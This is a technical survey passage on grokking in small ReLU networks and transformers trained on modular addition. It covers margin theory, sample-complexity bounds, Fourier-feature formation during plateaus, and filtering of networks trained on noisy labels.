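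Lyu and colleagues tested the dependence on $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ in 2023 with a ReLU network of 1,024 neurons, trained by gradient descent on 40% of the addition table mod 97. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps while held-out accuracy stayed near chance. Held-out accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. With their learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of $10^{-4}$, the weights shrink by a factor of $e$ every 5 million steps, so the jump came at a plausible time. By the formula, starting weights 100 times larger should delay the switch by about 23 million steps (own calculation). In the experiments, both larger starting weights and weaker weight decay delayed the jump. Without any weight decay, the network still reached perfect held-out accuracy, but gradually.

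The theorem on the switch applies to smooth networks with two possible labels, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks or modular addition, which has $p$ possible answers. Again, it shows only that training ends at a KKT point of the L2 margin problem, here defined on the training pairs alone.

The switch does not always help. On one linear task, Lyu and colleagues chose data for which the fixed-feature solution was already correct. Held-out accuracy reached 100% early but fell after the switch to nearly 50%, which is chance for two labels. They call this misgrokking. Margin maximisation improves held-out accuracy only if the true rule has a large margin under the norm that training favours.

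### How many pairs are enough

Fixed features are poorly suited to modular addition. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, trace this to a symmetry of the training method. One-hot inputs and random starting weights give the network no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 4 comes after 3. Renaming the numbers at random therefore leaves training the same on average, so learning addition is exactly as hard as learning all the shuffled tables.

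A network that learns its features can fit them to the table it is trained on. A fixed-feature method chooses its features before training, and they must work equally well for all the shuffled tables. With $n$ examples, the method can only combine $n$ fixed functions, which is too few to represent all the tables unless $n$ is a constant fraction of the possible examples. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that with fewer examples, the method's expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs 0.

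The comparison is with quadratic networks whose largest absolute weight is small relative to their scores. The table shows how many examples each method needs, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the regression version of the task, each example is a triple $(a,b,c)$, and the network outputs whether $c$ is the right answer to $a+b$.

| Task | Possible examples | Fixed features | Networks with a limited largest weight |
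|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer to a pair | $p^2$ | $p^2$ | $p^{5/3}$ |
| Judge a triple | $p^3$ | $p^3$ | $p^2$ |

For pairs, the guarantee applies to networks that have at least $8p$ neurons but no more than a constant multiple of $p$, and that fit the training set with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of order $p$. Their error rate on the whole table is at most of order $\sqrt{p^{5/3}/n}$. For $p=97$, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table. The required share shrinks like $p^{-1/3}$, so it halves when the modulus is eight times as large (own calculation).

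Cosine weights can achieve a margin of order $p$. If every list in the theorem's network with eight neurons per frequency has amplitude 1, the correct answer scores $2(p-1)$ and every wrong answer scores −2, a margin of $2p$ (own calculation). The generalisation guarantee holds for any weights within a constant factor of the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, whether or not they are cosines. It complements the theorem on addition, which determines the shape of the weights but does not cover held-out pairs.

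The table also makes the comparison look simpler than it is, because the lower bound for fixed features is on squared error, and a classifier can have a large squared error while getting every answer right. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a bound on accuracy also holds, but they do not prove it.

Their 2024 experiments used gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight and about $2p^{5/3}$ training pairs. The network's tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed greatly. They saw the same in a one-layer transformer. Smaller starting weights narrowed the gap between training and held-out accuracy, and sometimes closed it, but slowed learning. As the cosine construction predicts, the largest weight did not grow with $p$. However, they remark that their training did not seem to find the explicit cosine solution in Gromov's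 paper, so good held-out accuracy does not by itself show that a network has learned the predicted weights.

### What forms before held-out accuracy rises

A network's features can change before the switch. According to Chughtai and colleagues' summary of 2023 work on transformers by Nanda and colleagues, the components that compute the general rule form before the held-out loss drops. Memorised answers outweigh these components at first, and the loss drops when training removes the memorisation.

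In 2026, He and colleagues described the sequence in more detail. They trained on 75% of the addition table mod 23 with AdamW and a weight decay of 2. During the memorisation stage, the weights grow and the frequencies inside each neuron compete much as they do on the full table. Because some pairs are missing, however, several frequencies remain in each neuron, and the network fits the training pairs without learning the rule.

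In the next stage, the loss still drives the weights to grow while weight decay prunes each neuron's weaker frequencies, and the held-out loss falls sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly raises held-out accuracy towards 100%. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of $e$ every 5,000 steps, so it began to dominate after about two such periods (own calculation).

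During memorisation, held-out accuracy first fell from 5% to 0%. The network first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3). Its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image dropped to zero before it learned those too.

Mirror-image pairs such as (3, 4) and (4, 3) also complicate the measurement. The networks of He and colleagues use the same weight list for both inputs, so they give both pairs the same answer. About 72% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and a network that has only memorised the training set gets these right. Only the other 28%, around 37 pairs at $p=23$, test whether it has learned addition (own calculation).

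### Learning while the loss is flat

Lyu and colleagues argue that the margin starts to determine what the network learns after it has fitted its training data with a small loss. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that useful features can also form while the training loss is high and almost constant. They trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on 768 pairs, 80% of the table mod 31, and updated the hidden layer with a simplified form of Muon in which every step has the same length, however small the gradient is. The first-layer weights started large and shrank under weight decay.

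They fixed the configuration and a training window, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, before drawing 20 new starting points and training sets. The networks classified every training pair correctly throughout the window.

| Measurement in the 20 runs | Start of the window | End of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | about 1.5 | about 1.5, varying by 6.3–7.8% |
| Held-out accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
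| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |

The Fourier fraction is the share of the variance in the hidden neurons' activations, over all $p^2$ input pairs, that is explained by $(a+b) \bmod p$.

For comparison, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculate that the maximum-margin network in the theorem has a fraction of 2/5. Its neurons compute

$$(\cos x+\cos y)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos2x+\tfrac12\cos2y+\cos(x+y)+\cos(x-y),$$

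where $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$. The variances of the four waves are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4 : 4, and only $\cos(x+y)$ depends on the sum, so the fraction is 4/10.

The 0.40 applies to the theorem's network, which squares its inputs, while these networks use ReLU. A ReLU neuron with cosine input lists of the same frequency and amplitude has a fraction of only 0.114, because half of ReLU$(z)$ is the plain sum $z/2$, which adds variance but nothing that depends on $a+b$ alone. With square waves instead of cosines, the fraction is 0.111 (own calculation). At 0.12, the networks thus ended the window with about as much addition structure as clean single-frequency ReLU neurons would have. This does not prove that each neuron had a single frequency, since other weights can produce the same fraction.

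The loss, however, was far from the limit. A cross-entropy of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct answer. Lyu and Li's theorem on growing margins would apply to these 768 pairs only once the average loss fell below 0.0009 (own calculation), and only without weight decay. The features formed well before that point, so they do not need a vanishing penalty or a nearly zero loss. A quadratic network on the full table also needs no vanishing penalty, but no such result is known for the partial table.

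Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also tested the hidden features by fitting a new output layer to only the training pairs at various points, without putting it into the network. The new layer reached 90% held-out accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while the network itself took between 9,631 and 11,665 updates. The hidden features were therefore useful for held-out pairs thousands of updates before the network's own answers improved.

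Two theorems in the paper prove that a nearly flat loss, a rising Fourier fraction and recovering held-out accuracy can occur together, but only from specially constructed starting weights. One of them requires at least 515,302 neurons for $p=101$ (own calculation from the paper's formula). In experiments with one hidden layer and 10 runs per modulus, the networks met a stricter joint criterion in 9 runs at $p=23$, 4 at $p=31$ and none at $p=47$, 61 or 101. At those three moduli, some training pairs stayed misclassified during the window.

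In transformers, the training loss can rise while the network learns. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a one-block transformer on 20% of the addition table mod 113, and separately measured its accuracy on held-out pairs (a, b) for which (b, a) was also held out. While accuracy on these pairs rose, the training loss went up by a median of 33%. The network got every training pair right at every check during the rise, and all 10 runs ended with a held-out accuracy of at least 99.9%. The rise in loss depended on a factor that multiplied all the network's output scores and shrank slowly during training. When they held this factor fixed, the loss fell instead.

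### Training on wrong answers

Networks trained partly on wrong labels are another test of the predicted weights, because they have to memorise those labels and can still learn the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks on half of the addition table mod 113, mostly with AdamW, after replacing up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong ones. With 80% wrong labels, the networks' own answers on held-out pairs were poor.

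Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output list and removed everything else from all three of the neuron's lists. Without further training, the filtered network answered held-out pairs almost perfectly. The removed parts had mainly fitted the wrong labels.

The network can still learn the rule with this much noise because the wrong labels are spread over many different answers. Even when 80% of labels are wrong, a training pair is 28 times as likely to have the correct label as any particular wrong one (own calculation).

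The filter imposes one frequency per neuron, so the filtered weights cannot confirm that part of the theorem. However, the filter leaves the phases free, so they provide a test of the phase relation that the theorem requires, $\theta_u+\theta_v\approx\theta_w$. The phases satisfied this relation in a network with 1,025 neurons and 30% wrong labels. Replacing ReLU with squaring after training preserved or improved held-out accuracy and made the network fit the wrong labels less well.

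These trained networks are not maximum-margin solutions for addition, since they also reproduce wrong labels. Part of each neuron's weights has the predicted form, and the memorised labels are spread over the neuron's other frequencies. Liu and Lu also tried dividing the network into neurons that generalise and neurons that memorise, but this improved held-out accuracy less than filtering by frequency did.
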